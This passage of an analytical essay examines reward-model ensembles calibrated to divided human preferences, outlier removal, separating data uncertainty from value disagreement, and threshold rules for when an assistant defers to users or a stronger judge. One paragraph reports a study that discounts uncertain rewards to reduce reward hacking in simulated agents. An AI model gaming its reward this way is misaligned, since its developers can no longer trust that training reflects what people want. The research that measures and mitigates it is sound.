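| PersonalLLM | 10 reward models | 76% | 0.26 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 7.6 people | 84% | 0.40 |

On all four datasets, two to four members were enough for an ensemble to achieve a lower calibration error than the best possible single ranking, which matches the majority preference on every pair. The gains tapered off at around six members.

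### A low bar

A single ranking predicts that either 0 or 100 per cent of people prefer a given response in a pair, so it does badly wherever people are divided. If a fraction q of people hold the minority preference, the ranking's squared error is at least q². A model that always predicts 50 per cent has an error of (½ − q)², or q² + ¼ − q, which is less than q² whenever the majority share is below 75 per cent.

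According to the shares in the table, always predicting 50 per cent would beat the best single ranking by 0.12 on MultiPref and by 0.01 on HelpSteer2. Two equally weighted members could do this without learning anything about people, if one were any reward function and the other its exact negative. On PersonalLLM and Reddit TL;DR, always predicting 50 per cent would do worse than the best single ranking, by 0.01 and 0.09 respectively. Assuming that the held-out prompts resemble the rest, the ensembles that beat the single ranking on those two datasets must have learned something about which pairs divide the voters.

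A single model that outputs probabilities would be a fairer baseline. *Judging with Confidence* proves that a judge trained with a reward based on squared error gets the highest expected reward when it reports the true share of people who prefer a response. If training succeeds, one such judge is calibrated on every pair. The first member of each ensemble already outputs such a probability because it was trained on the vote shares, but the calibration measure uses only which response the member ranks higher. Comparing the full ensemble with that member's probability would have shown what the other seven members add.

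Halpern and colleagues want an ensemble to give accurate shares, and they also hope that each member has a coherent viewpoint. Developers could then train a separate language model on each member and let users choose among the models. Halpern and colleagues argue that the obvious alternative, asking one language model to adopt a perspective, often gives inconsistent or stereotyped results. The case for using several members therefore depends on whether each one represents a viewpoint that somebody could hold.

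### Members that match nobody

Suppose people divide 60 to 40 on three unrelated questions: whether an answer about gifts should be long, whether a joke should be rude, and whether an assistant should describe ways to discipline a pet. An ensemble with two members can match all three splits exactly if one member, with a weight of 0.6, always sides with the majority and the other, with a weight of 0.4, always sides with the minority. But if people's opinions on the three questions are independent, only about 22 per cent of people side with the majority on all three, and about 6 per cent with the minority. The other 72 per cent hold combinations of opinions that neither member represents.

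Fitting to residuals tends to produce members like these because the second model learns to oppose the first on whatever people are divided about. On MultiPref, the second member's rankings correlated negatively with those of six of the other seven members, with coefficients as low as −0.33. This is consistent with a model trained to contradict the others, but it could also reflect a real minority. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot recover the true mixture of annotators from vote shares, and aim only for some ensemble that matches the shares.

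The ensemble members do differ from one another. Each was used to select the best of 100 responses to prompts about contested topics. For a prompt asking whether the Bible is based on facts, the first five members all selected cautious answers, which differed mainly in emphasis and length. For a prompt asking for the most difficult sport, the first and fifth members selected the same answer, and the third selected one that included chess. These differences look more like the matters of taste that divide annotators in MultiPref than like rival moral outlooks. Low correlations between members don't establish that they represent plural values either, because unrelated random rankings would also have low correlations.

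When an assistant has more than two responses to choose from, what it may do depends on which mixture of rankings the ensemble contains. Suppose that in one population, half of the people rank A first, B second and C third, and the other half rank them in reverse. In a second population, all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pair splits 50/50 in both, so an ensemble that copied either population would be perfectly calibrated on pairs for both. But B is the first choice of nobody in the first population and of a third of people in the second. Levi's criterion permits an option if at least one permissible function ranks it best, so it forbids B in the first case and permits it in the second. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026) shows more generally that shares for pairs do not determine shares of first choices among larger sets, and that the reverse is also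 true. Halpern and colleagues note the same limitation and suggest collecting rankings or best-of-several choices.

### Noise that looks like plurality

The definition of pairwise calibration assumes each annotator has a fixed preference on every pair, so it counts every difference between labels as a difference between people. Suppose all annotators prefer the same response on every prompt, but each clicks the wrong button a tenth of the time. On every pair, 90 per cent of the labels would then favour the preferred response. An ensemble of ten equally weighted reward models could match these labels if each model reversed the ranking on a different tenth of the prompts. The ensemble would be perfectly calibrated to the labels, but the unanimity rule would leave every comparison undecided even though the annotators all agree.

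Halpern and colleagues correct for having few annotators. With n votes per pair, even a perfectly calibrated ensemble has a measured error of p*(1 − p*)/n, which is 0.06 for four votes from a population that splits 60 to 40. The correction accounts for chance in which people voted, but not for votes that misreport their preferences.

Forced guesses have the same effect as slips, and removing ties doesn't solve the problem. In preparing MultiPref, Halpern and colleagues left out the annotations that marked a tie. If three annotators call a pair a tie and the fourth prefers A, A then has all the remaining votes and the pair looks unanimous. Fang and colleagues count a tie as half a vote for each side, which gives A 62.5 per cent of the same four votes. That looks like a division, although nobody preferred B. (The average majority share of 63 per cent for MultiPref is itself puzzling, because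 four coin tosses would produce 69 per cent on average. The way ties entered the count may have lowered it.)

A person torn between two priorities doesn't fit the definition either. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) models people as having several priorities, each with its own preferences over the options, and lets the priorities conflict instead of averaging them. Representing such a person would take at least two functions in the set. Pairwise calibration gives her one vote per comparison, so it records the conflict as a firm preference for whichever response she picked.

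PersonalLLM is by far the largest of the four datasets, with 263,256 pairs, but its votes come from reward models. An ensemble that matches those votes reproduces the disagreements of an earlier ensemble, and those disagreements may come from differences in training.

### Small minorities and the unanimity rule

The unanimity rule is meant to protect minorities by leaving a comparison open if even one function dissents, but this works only if the set includes a function that represents the minority. If each of eight functions came from a different person chosen at random, a minority of 10 per cent would have no function in the set 43 per cent of the time, and a minority of 5 per cent would have none 66 per cent of the time.

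Training for calibration can also exclude small minorities. With eight equal weights, each member stands for 12.5 per cent of people. On a pair where 5 per cent dissent, the squared error is 0.0025 if no member represents the minority and 0.0056 if one does. The better-calibrated set therefore leaves the minority out, and the unanimity rule then treats the comparison as settled. Learned weights can be smaller than one eighth, which helps, but a few members still have to represent different small minorities across thousands of prompts.

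As the set gains members, a rule that requires unanimity settles fewer comparisons. With one function per person, even a perfectly calibrated set would be unanimous only where every person agrees, so the rule would settle almost none. Errors in the functions would leave even fewer settled.

One compromise is to settle a comparison when, say, at least 90 per cent of the weight is on one side, but this rule can violate transitivity and so loses the coherence that the multi-utility theorem guarantees. Suppose 80 per cent of people rank A above B above C, 10 per cent rank B above C above A, and 10 per cent rank C above A above B. Then 90 per cent prefer A to B and 90 per cent prefer B to C, but only 80 per cent prefer A to C. The rule therefore ranks A above B and B above C but leaves A and C unranked.

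Setting any such threshold also means deciding how small a minority must be before the assistant may ignore it. Calibration gives the share of people who prefer each answer, but no reason to set the threshold at 90 per cent rather than 99. A 5 per cent minority that finds an answer degrading probably has a stronger claim to keep a comparison open than one that prefers shorter answers.

### Removing outliers

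A calibrated ensemble could contain members that most people would find objectionable. To identify them, Halpern and colleagues define a member's disagreement score as the chance that it ranks a random pair differently from a random annotator. In a perfectly calibrated ensemble, a member is an outlier if its score is more than β times the lowest score that any reward function could achieve, where β is a number that the developer chooses. If the ensemble has calibration error ε, the cutoff rises by (β + 1)√ε.

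They prove that for any β of at least 2, outliers have at most 1/(β − 1) of the total weight. If a developer removes them all, the remaining ensemble has an error of at most (√ε + 1/(β − 1))². For example, when β = 11, a perfectly calibrated ensemble has at most 10 per cent of its weight on members that disagree with people more than 11 times as often as the best function does, and removing them leaves a typical miss of at most 10 percentage points.

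The guarantee is weak where people disagree a lot, because even the best function then has a high score. On Reddit TL;DR, where voters agreed most, the lowest possible score is at least 16 per cent and the highest is at most 84 per cent, so no function can score more than 5.25 times the lowest. For any smaller β, the theorem allows outliers to hold at least 24 per cent of the weight. The corresponding figure for HelpSteer2 is 54 per cent.

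Removing an unusual member can correct an error or exclude people, depending on why the member is unusual. Suppose 90 per cent of people share one set of values, and the other 10 per cent have the opposite preference on half of all pairs. The disagreement score is 5 per cent for the majority's function and 45 per cent for the minority's. With β set to 6, the minority's function is an outlier. Removing it adds only 0.005 to the calibration error, but the remaining members then agree on every pair, so the unanimity rule, which had left half of the comparisons open, now settles them all in the majority's favour.

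Suppose instead that everybody agrees, but members with 10 per cent of the weight have learned to reward padding and get half of the pairs wrong. Removing them would improve the ensemble. The procedure cannot distinguish this case from the other, because it ranks members by their distance from the ensemble's own votes and uses no data about people.

Someone has to look at what the unusual member prefers and whether anyone shares its preferences. If the dataset records who gave each label, developers can check whether the member predicts some annotators' choices on new prompts better than the majority's function does. If it does, removing it would exclude those people's views. If it predicts nobody's choices well, it is probably a training fault or a leftover of residual fitting. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design*, treat whose perspectives to include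 and preserve as a separate question from how to document disagreement. Removing outliers by their score decides that question by how common a view is. The score also doesn't measure whether a value function is permissible, because how common a preference is doesn't determine whether it is defensible.

### Separate outputs for ignorance and division

Other researchers represent ignorance and division separately instead of using one spread of members for both. *Separating Value Disagreement from Data Uncertainty in Pluralistic Preference Data* (2026) trains a model with two separate paths, one that learns the population's average preference and one that learns how widely preferences vary around it. Training signals for one path do not alter the other. The model is "credal", meaning it works with sets of probability distributions instead of a single one.

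On synthetic data, where the right answers were known, the model was substantially better than the baseline at ranking items by how much missing data affected them, and no worse at recovering the dispersion. On a subset of HelpSteer3 where annotators disagreed, its two estimates were far less correlated than the baseline's. The researchers propose that developers use the estimates to sort pairs, collecting labels from more annotators where there are too few and preserving the disagreement where people truly divide. For example, a pair with one vote on each side needs more votes, while a pair with a hundred on each side does not. In a preliminary simulation with held-out annotators, the rule sorted pairs in the predicted direction.

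Low correlation between the two estimates is weak evidence on its own, because pure noise would also be uncorrelated with everything. Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026) make this point about their own text classifiers in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models*. They cite a benchmark of 19 methods whose estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had correlations of at least 0.78, and attribute this to calculating both from the same predicted probabilities. They instead give each estimate its own parameters and training target. The estimate of the model's ignorance is trained to predict the size of the model's errors, and the other estimate is trained to predict how much annotators disagree. They prove that neither target affects the other output's parameters, then test separately whether each output measures what it should. Without the error target, the estimate of ignorance stayed roughly constant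 from one text to the next, even though the two outputs were just as completely separated.

Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, estimate a model's ignorance separately from the ambiguity of the text. Their system, CREDENCE, attaches an ensemble of five heads to a frozen language model and takes the variance between them as a sign of ignorance. Another output, trained on annotator disagreement, estimates ambiguity. For a restaurant review that reads "The waiter was efficient, I suppose", the heads might disagree because they were trained on few hedged sentences, or people might disagree about whether this is praise. The table compares the smallest version of CREDENCE with an ordinary ensemble of five models, showing how well each system's estimate of ignorance correlated with its errors and how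 well its estimate of ambiguity correlated with the annotators' responses.

| Dataset | Errors, ordinary ensemble | Errors, CREDENCE | Annotators, ordinary ensemble | Annotators, CREDENCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 0.201 | 0.251 | 0.345 | 0.742 |
| Emotions | 0.056 | 0.089 | 0.112 | 0.183 |
| Hate speech | 0.195 | 0.234 | 0.267 | 0.412 |

Disagreement between the heads predicted errors only weakly, much as Gleave and Irving found for reward models. The output trained on annotators did better at its own task, as expected, since no other method had learned from their disagreement. Its best result calls for caution because the researchers measured ambiguity by how often annotators answered "unknown", which they did in 52 per cent of the restaurant labels. If a review never mentions the noise level, all annotators may answer "unknown" without disagreeing.

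CREDENCE's rules resemble those for preference data. The system handles a case itself when disagreement among its heads and ambiguity in the case are both low. It asks for more data when only disagreement is high, sends the case to a person when only ambiguity is high, and abstains when both are high.

A third approach represents uncertainty in the labels. Wang and Chau (2026), in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, argue that fitting a model many times, as an ensemble does, cannot recover possibilities that developers discarded when they fixed the training targets. They replace each target with a credal set and, following Levi, treat its members as permissible probability models. They train one output of their classifier on the worst case in each set and another on the best case, and measure uncertainty by the distance between the two outputs.

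Their standard recipe treats the top label's observed share as a minimum and leaves the rest unspecified. For a pair of responses where three of four annotators prefer A, it would allow any share for A from 75 to 100 per cent. The set therefore allows the minority to be smaller than observed, even zero, but not larger. If the population splits 60 to 40, four votes will favour one response by at least three to one about 65 per cent of the time, and the set will then exclude the true share. For preference data, a range that extends both above and below the observed share, and narrows as votes accumulate, would be safer.

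All of these models learn about division from raw disagreement between labels, which includes slips and forced guesses, so a rule to preserve disagreement would preserve these too. Separate paths would be more useful if developers trained the second path on the persistent disagreement that Saravanan and colleagues estimate from repeated labels, and added another output for the share of people who abstain.

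## Deferring on comparisons the set leaves undecided

When an assistant's reward models split over two responses, the assistant still has to do something. A deferral rule determines when it picks a response itself and when it leaves the choice to someone else. The rule has four steps:

1. Subtract each member's score for response B from its score for response A, which gives one margin per member.
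2. Measure the split, meaning the share of members on the smaller side. It is zero if all the margins have the same sign and 50 per cent if the members divide evenly.
3. Compare the split with a threshold that the developer has chosen.
4. If the split is at or below the threshold, give the response that most members favour. If it is above, defer by asking the user, offering both responses or handing the choice to a person.

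Suppose five members give the long necklace answer margins of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2 over the short one. One of the five prefers the short answer, a split of 20 per cent, so an assistant that defers only above 25 per cent gives the long answer. The unanimity rule sets the threshold at zero, so an assistant that follows it defers.

Kangyu Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, suggests the unanimity version of the rule to help AI agents recognise hard choices, such as whether to holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona. Each member of the set would trade cost against architecture at a slightly different permissible rate. The rule's results therefore depend heavily on which rates the developer allows. Wang points out that preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake each do better on some objective, yet nobody finds that choice hard. The rule would still defer on it if even one member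 valued only cake.

The rule can fail by deferring when the answer is clear, which wastes someone's time, or by giving a verdict when people are divided or all the members are wrong. Raising the disagreement threshold for deferral makes needless deferrals rarer but unwarranted verdicts more common. Lowering it does the reverse, but even a threshold of zero doesn't prevent errors that all members share, because those errors produce no disagreement.

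### Strict unanimity and the size of the set

Strict unanimity leaves more comparisons undecided as a set grows, because each added member may rank a pair wrongly and break the agreement. The table below shows how often the rule defers on clear comparisons, where everyone prefers the same response, when each member gets 10 per cent of them wrong. The members' errors are independent in the first two rows.

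In the last two rows, all members are wrong together on 5 per cent of comparisons. On the rest, each member errs independently, often enough to bring its total error rate to 10 per cent.

| Members | Errors | Clear comparisons deferred | Unanimous verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Independent | 41% | 1 in 59,000 |
| 20 | Independent | 88% | Almost none |
| 5 | Half shared | 23% | 6% |
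| 20 | Half shared | 63% | 13% |

When members of the five-member set share errors, the set defers about half as often, although each member is as inaccurate as before. A developer who looked only at how often the assistant interrupts people would think the set with shared errors was better. Going from five members to twenty turns many correct verdicts into deferrals but leaves the shared errors unanimous, so a larger fraction of the remaining verdicts is wrong.

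With a threshold above zero, the rate of deferral depends much less on the size of the set. If the rule tolerates dissent from up to 20 per cent of members, and errors are independent, a set of five defers on 8 per cent of the clear comparisons and a set of twenty on 4 per cent. But if the set's vote shares match the population's, the rule also decides against any group of up to 20 per cent of people whenever everyone else disagrees with it.

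### What an interruption is worth

The threshold should depend on what each mistake costs. Let q be the probability that the response the assistant would give is the wrong one for this user, W the cost of giving the wrong one, and I the cost of an interruption. Acting costs qW on average. Asking costs I, if the user's reply settles the matter. So the assistant should ask when

q > I / W.

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) traces this principle to Chow, who showed in 1970 that a classifier should decline to classify when its risk of error exceeds the penalty for declining.

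At 240 words a minute, the long necklace answer takes about 75 seconds longer to read than the short one. If a wrong answer wastes that much of the user's time and a question takes 15 seconds, the assistant should ask once q exceeds 20 per cent. If wrongly taking an action, such as deleting files, would be 200 times as bad as asking a question, the threshold is half a per cent. If asking is more than half as bad as choosing wrongly, the assistant should never ask, because the likelier of two responses is wrong at most half the time.

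The split can stand in for q only in some kinds of set. With posterior samples, the share that favour response B is the probability that B is better, provided the prior and the model of the labels are right. In a pairwise-calibrated set, it is the share of people who prefer B, on average over many comparisons, and so roughly the chance that a randomly chosen user does. If the members of an ensemble differ only in their seeds, the share measures neither, and the developer has to measure, on fresh comparisons, how often the assistant's verdict is wrong at each level of split. The verdict should be checked against individual users' preferences rather than the majority's label. When people divide 60 to 40, a verdict that matches the majority's label counts as correct even though it gives 40 per cent of users the wrong response.

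Measuring may show that no threshold on the split is strict enough. In the table, when half of the errors are shared, five members who all agree are still wrong 6 per cent of the time. An assistant about to delete files should therefore ask even when every member agrees.

Sawarni and colleagues reward abstention during training. Their method learns from past cases which of two treatments to give each patient, and it may abstain. An abstention receives the average outcome of the two treatments plus a small bonus p, so it scores higher than the better treatment when the two outcomes differ by less than 2p. The method uses half of the data to find the policy with the best estimated outcomes and others that do nearly as well. It modifies each of these near-best policies to abstain wherever its choice differs from the best policy's, then uses the other half of the data to choose among the modified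 policies.

This resembles deferring where an ensemble splits. The learned policy's shortfall against the best policy that never abstains is guaranteed to shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n for n patients. Without the bonus, the rate is 1/√n, so halving the shortfall takes four times as much data instead of twice as much. The gain comes from not having to rank treatments that are nearly equal on average. But a treatment's average effect can be near zero either because it does nothing or because it greatly helps half of a group of similar patients and harms the rest. The method has reason to abstain in both cases, and its abstentions don't distinguish them.

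### How reliable the flags are

*RewardUQ* is the main test of whether a reward model's uncertainty can support such a rule. It counts a prediction as confident if the intervals around the two scores do not overlap, and as true if the model scores the accepted response higher. An assistant following the rule would act on confident predictions and defer on the others, so a confident false prediction would lead to a wrong verdict and an unconfident true one to a needless deferral.

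To compare models, the study combines these counts in one score. With T true predictions, of which CT are confident, and F false ones, of which CF are confident, the score is

CT / (T + αF) − CF / (F + αT).

At α = 0 it compares how often the model is confident when right and when wrong. Larger values give more weight to overall accuracy, and the study uses α = 0.2.

Two invented models from the study's appendix show what the score leaves out. Each makes 110 predictions.

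| | Confident true | Unconfident true | Confident false | Unconfident false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40 | 60 | 2 | 8 |
| Model 2 | 70 | 30 | 5 | 5 |

The models tie at α = 0, but at α = 0.2 Model 2 leads by 0.52 to 0.33. A deferral rule based on Model 2 would interrupt people 33 fewer times than one based on Model 1 and make three more wrong choices. Model 2 is therefore better only if a wrong choice does less harm than 11 interruptions. For deleting files, Model 1 would be preferable despite its lower score.

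The study compared ensembles of heads, ensembles of adapters, dropout and a Bayesian linear head. It trained them on three preference datasets, with base models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on RewardBench. The Bayesian head scored highest in most settings, but it scored lower than the ensemble of heads when both were trained on the UltraFeedback dataset.

The choice of base model mattered more than the choice of method. Some base models were general-purpose Qwen 3 language models, and others were Qwen 3 models that another team had already trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. Starting from the reward models raised both accuracy and the rate of confident true predictions. It helped most with the Bayesian head and the ensemble of heads, which leave the base model frozen and so depend on its embeddings. On the general-purpose models, these two methods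 did worse than adapters and dropout. The flags worked best where the members had the most training in common, which is awkward for anyone who wants to read the members as separate value functions.

Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. As models grew, the rate of confident false predictions fell more slowly than the rate of confident true predictions rose. A larger model would therefore reduce interruptions to people more than it would reduce the errors that deferral is meant to catch. Calibration was mostly good, with average errors below 0.10 for the predicted probabilities and below 0.04 for their bounds, but the bounds for the ensemble of heads became noticeably worse on the largest general-purpose model.

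Interval width determines when a model counts as confident, and the study set it differently for different methods. Intervals extended two standard deviations either way for heads and dropout, but only half a standard deviation for the Bayesian head. Some of the differences between methods may therefore come from how easily each one counted as confident. The test also covers only part of what a deferral rule has to do, because every pair in RewardBench has one accepted response and a model gains nothing by being unconfident about a pair on which people are divided.

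### Passing the comparison to a stronger judge

An assistant can defer to another model instead of a person. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) sent uncertain comparisons to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before giving a verdict. Their reward model was a single network that reads both responses and outputs a margin. Its uncertainty estimate grows as a pair moves away from the training data, and computing it requires neither an ensemble nor several passes. The table compares sending the judge the most uncertain pairs with sending it the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

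| Benchmark | Share sent | Accuracy, none sent | Uncertain pairs sent | Random pairs sent | All sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 87.3% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 92.3% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 87.3% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 68.0% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 88.1% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 68.0% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending the judge 42.5 per cent of the pairs gave 86 per cent of the improvement from sending them all, in a little over half the time. The judge also took longer on the uncertain pairs than on random ones, which suggests that they were harder.

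The benefit was uneven. At the highest share on RM-Bench, accuracy rose by 24 percentage points in both maths and code, but by only 6 in chat. Maths and code have right answers that a stronger model can work out, and chat may have fewer of them. Xu and colleagues had expected that a judge might not help much where human preferences themselves vary, so they routed pairs only by the uncertainty that comes from limited data. Their judge could declare a tie, which the system treated as a margin of zero. For the necklace answers, the judge would have to choose one or call them equal, and neither verdict records that people want different things.

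Xu and colleagues then used the combined system to train a language model. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rose from 24.5 to 28.1 per cent with the reward model alone. It reached 29.8 per cent when the judge also decided the most uncertain 18 per cent of comparisons, and 28.5 per cent when the judge decided a similar number chosen at random. These differences of a point or two may well be chance, because another run that sent a random 6 per cent of comparisons to the judge reached only 26.5 per cent, less than the reward model alone.

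The researchers suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators instead. That would be the natural choice for questions of value, but a model did the judging because people would have been too slow. The run with the best result needed 21,363 verdicts. At a minute each, people would have taken about 356 hours to supply them, and training would have had to wait for their answers.

### Penalties, and choosing among many candidates

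Developers more often handle uncertain rewards during training, without asking anyone, by penalising them or dropping the uncertain examples. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* gives a reward less weight when ensemble members or annotators disagree about it, and reports up to 93.6 per cent fewer reward-hacking incidents. The experiments used grid worlds and simulated walking robots, with artificial annotators. The method assumes that the error in a reward is never large where both kinds of disagreement are small. An error shared by all members and annotators would break this assumption.

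Even when it works, a penalty does something different from deferral. Consider three responses and two value functions:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function 1 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Function 2 | 0 | 10 | 4 |

A and B each have an average score of 5, with a standard deviation of 5. C has an average of 4 and no spread. A rule that subtracts more than a fifth of the standard deviation from the average will choose C, and so will a rule that ranks responses by their lowest score. If the functions are rival guesses about what everyone wants, choosing C protects against relying on the wrong guess. But if each function represents the values of half the users, everyone gets a response that scores 4 when they could have had one that scores 10. Since training pushes the language model towards responses like C, users may never learn that A and B were possible.

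C also shows a gap in the deferral rule, which so far has compared only two responses at a time. Every pair in the table is undecided, so neither A nor B beats C under both functions. An assistant that discarded a response only when another response beat it under both functions would keep all three. But Levi's criterion rules out C, because C is not the best response under either function.

Levi's verdict looks right here. Tossing a coin between A and B has an expected score of 5 under each function, which is more than C's 4, although no single response beats C under both. The coin toss is compared with C within each function, so the two functions' scores don't need to be on a common scale.

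If C scored 6 under both functions, it would beat the coin toss. It would still not be best under either function, but it would be best under their equally weighted average. Adding that average to the set doesn't change how any two responses compare, as the multi-utility theorem allows, but it makes C admissible under Levi's criterion. So with three or more responses, a developer has to decide whether the set should include compromises between the functions, which made no difference with two.

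A good compromise can also make asking pointless. Suppose a fourth response, D, scores 9.5 under both functions. Asking the user would gain at most half a point, so the assistant should give D unless a question would be hardly any trouble to the user. With many candidates, a workable rule is to choose a response that falls only slightly short of the best under every member. If there is none, the assistant would offer the responses that at least one member ranks first, and there are never more of these than there are members.

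An assistant choosing among many candidates would defer constantly unless it made some allowance for near-ties. Even with only 16 candidates, Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models from different pretraining runs usually ranked different candidates first.

### Whether the source of a split matters

Whether disagreement reflects plural values or estimation error often doesn't matter for the immediate choice. If there is a 40 per cent chance that this user wants the short necklace answer, the expected loss from giving the long one is the same whether 40 per cent of users want the short one or the developers are unsure what nearly all users want. The threshold I / W therefore applies in both cases.

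The source does matter for what should happen next.

| Source of the split | Who can help | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Too little relevant data | Any suitable annotators | Collect labels on comparisons of this kind |
| Users want different things | This user | Ask, and remember the reply |
| The request is unclear | This user | Ask what they meant |
| The user's own values leave it open | Nobody has the answer yet | Show the options and what each one gives up |

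Choosing the wrong row can waste users' time or labeling effort. If nearly everyone wants the short answer and the members have failed to learn this, asking a million users at 15 seconds each takes more than 4,000 hours of their time, when a few hundred labels would have shown the same thing. If users do differ, a few hundred labels improve the estimate of how many prefer each answer but don't show which one the current user wants.

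The source of the disagreement also affects how useful a question is. A reply that clears up an ambiguous request helps only with that request, but one that reveals a stable taste for short answers also helps in later conversations. If one 15-second question guides the next 50 responses, it takes 0.3 seconds per response, and the threshold in the necklace example drops from 20 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

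The members' margins do not show which row applies. Saravanan and colleagues' rule for denoising, personalising or querying and CREDENCE's rule for routing cases sort cases in broadly similar ways, but both need more information than the fact that the members disagree. Deferring to users can provide some of it. If 95 per cent of the users asked choose the short answer, the disagreement was probably estimation error, and the assistant can stop asking. If users divide and later repeat their own choices, the disagreement reflects different preferences among them. The assistant gets these replies only on comparisons that the rule deferred, however, so they can't reveal errors that the members share.

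### Chang's case for leaving hard choices to people

Calculating losses does not settle the case in the table's last row, where a person's values permit either option. On Levi's view, neither choice is a mistake, so W is zero and the assistant has no reason to ask. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, argues that it should ask.

Chang calls two options "on a par" if they can be compared but neither is better and they are not equally good. Typically each is better in some respects, as with a career in medicine and one in architecture. She distinguishes this from uncertainty, from options that cannot be compared at all, and from vagueness about the standard. She holds that nothing about how the options relate forbids tossing a coin in those three cases, but that being on a par never makes it permissible. A machine that makes choices for people should therefore recognise hard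 choices and, as Wang quotes her, stop and wait for human input.

In an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she explains that someone who commits to one of two options on a par creates a new reason in its favour, and that a machine cannot make this commitment on anyone's behalf. A person who commits to philosophy over law, for example, then has more reason to be a philosopher. When the interviewer objects that a machine that ignored parity would still do well in the easy cases, she compares it to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. Even if none of these choices is bad, the child becomes the person the parents wanted.

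By this argument, I / W omits the value to someone of making a choice herself. If V is that value, the assistant should ask when qW + V > I. V is large for a career but surely close to zero for the length of an answer about jewellery, which a person might reasonably prefer not to think about. Wang makes a similar point against Chang, that an arbitrary pick seems entirely appropriate in the choice between Lisbon and Barcelona.

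Her proposal is also hard to carry out with reward models, because the machine must tell parity from uncertainty, and it may toss a coin in only one of those cases. Ensemble members can split in either case. The split can also survive a small improvement to one option in either case, although this is the usual sign that two options are not simply equal. If lack of data has left one member with a margin of 2 and another with a margin of −2, correcting a typo in one response won't make them agree.

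Reward models also compare responses, whereas Chang is concerned with the options in a person's life. Gold and silver may well be on a par for the user who asked about the necklace, but every member might favour a response that firmly recommends gold. The deferral rule would then not apply, and the assistant would push the user towards gold even though the choice is hard. The members might also split over two responses that both leave the choice of metal to the user and differ only in length. To follow Chang, developers would have to reward responses that set out a hard choice and leave it open, and the language-model judges that mark down clarifying questions might well penalise those responses.

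### Interruptions, and defaults that take sides

Wang objects to always handing hard choices back, mainly because doing so defeats the purpose of delegating. A self-driving car may face many hard choices on one journey, and returning each to the driver would be dangerous. Software has also made decisions for people for decades without recognising any choice as hard, and few have complained. Office tasks are less urgent, but the interruptions add up. An agent that makes 30 clear comparisons during a task, using the five-member set with independent errors and a strict unanimity rule, would stop about 12 times. Someone who has to answer that many needless questions may start approving everything, including the choices that matter.

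Wang lists two alternatives to deferring. The agent can pick arbitrarily, which is quick and easy but unsuitable for grave choices. Or it can resolve the choice as a person might, by revising its own objectives until it prefers one option. Wang argues that no known technology lets an AI agent do this with anything like human autonomy. Building such an agent would also risk giving it goals that its users don't share. Developers therefore have to settle the trade-off in advance for choices that are both urgent and grave, and the people affected should have a say then.

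Deferral isn't neutral either. Offering both necklace answers gives the user 409 words to read, which is the worst outcome for someone who wanted 53. Asking which length they prefer suits people who like to be consulted but annoys those who wanted a quick reply. When a user asks for acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically and the assistant waits for a person to review the request, the user gets no answer in the meantime, which is what people who favor refusing would want. In Sawarni and colleagues' setting, abstaining can mean falling back on a trusted existing policy, which someone also had to choose.

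A default can favour one side less if the other side can easily reverse it. An assistant could give the short necklace answer and offer to expand it, so someone who wanted the long one would lose only a few seconds. If it gave the long answer first, someone who wanted the short one couldn't get back the time spent reading 356 words. This approach doesn't work for the pet, because the user can't undo harm to the animal by asking for a different answer.

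The pet example also shows that the user is not always the right person to ask. Chang's account concerns one person's choice, and a commitment gives reasons to the person who makes it. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) extends her idea to groups whose members have different stakes in a system. It argues that developers should look for such choices during development and resolve them through feedback from those affected, rather than choose on their behalf. If the members disagree about how an assistant should discuss a medical treatment or a local election, one user's reply can settle what that user would like to read, but not what the assistant should tell everyone else.
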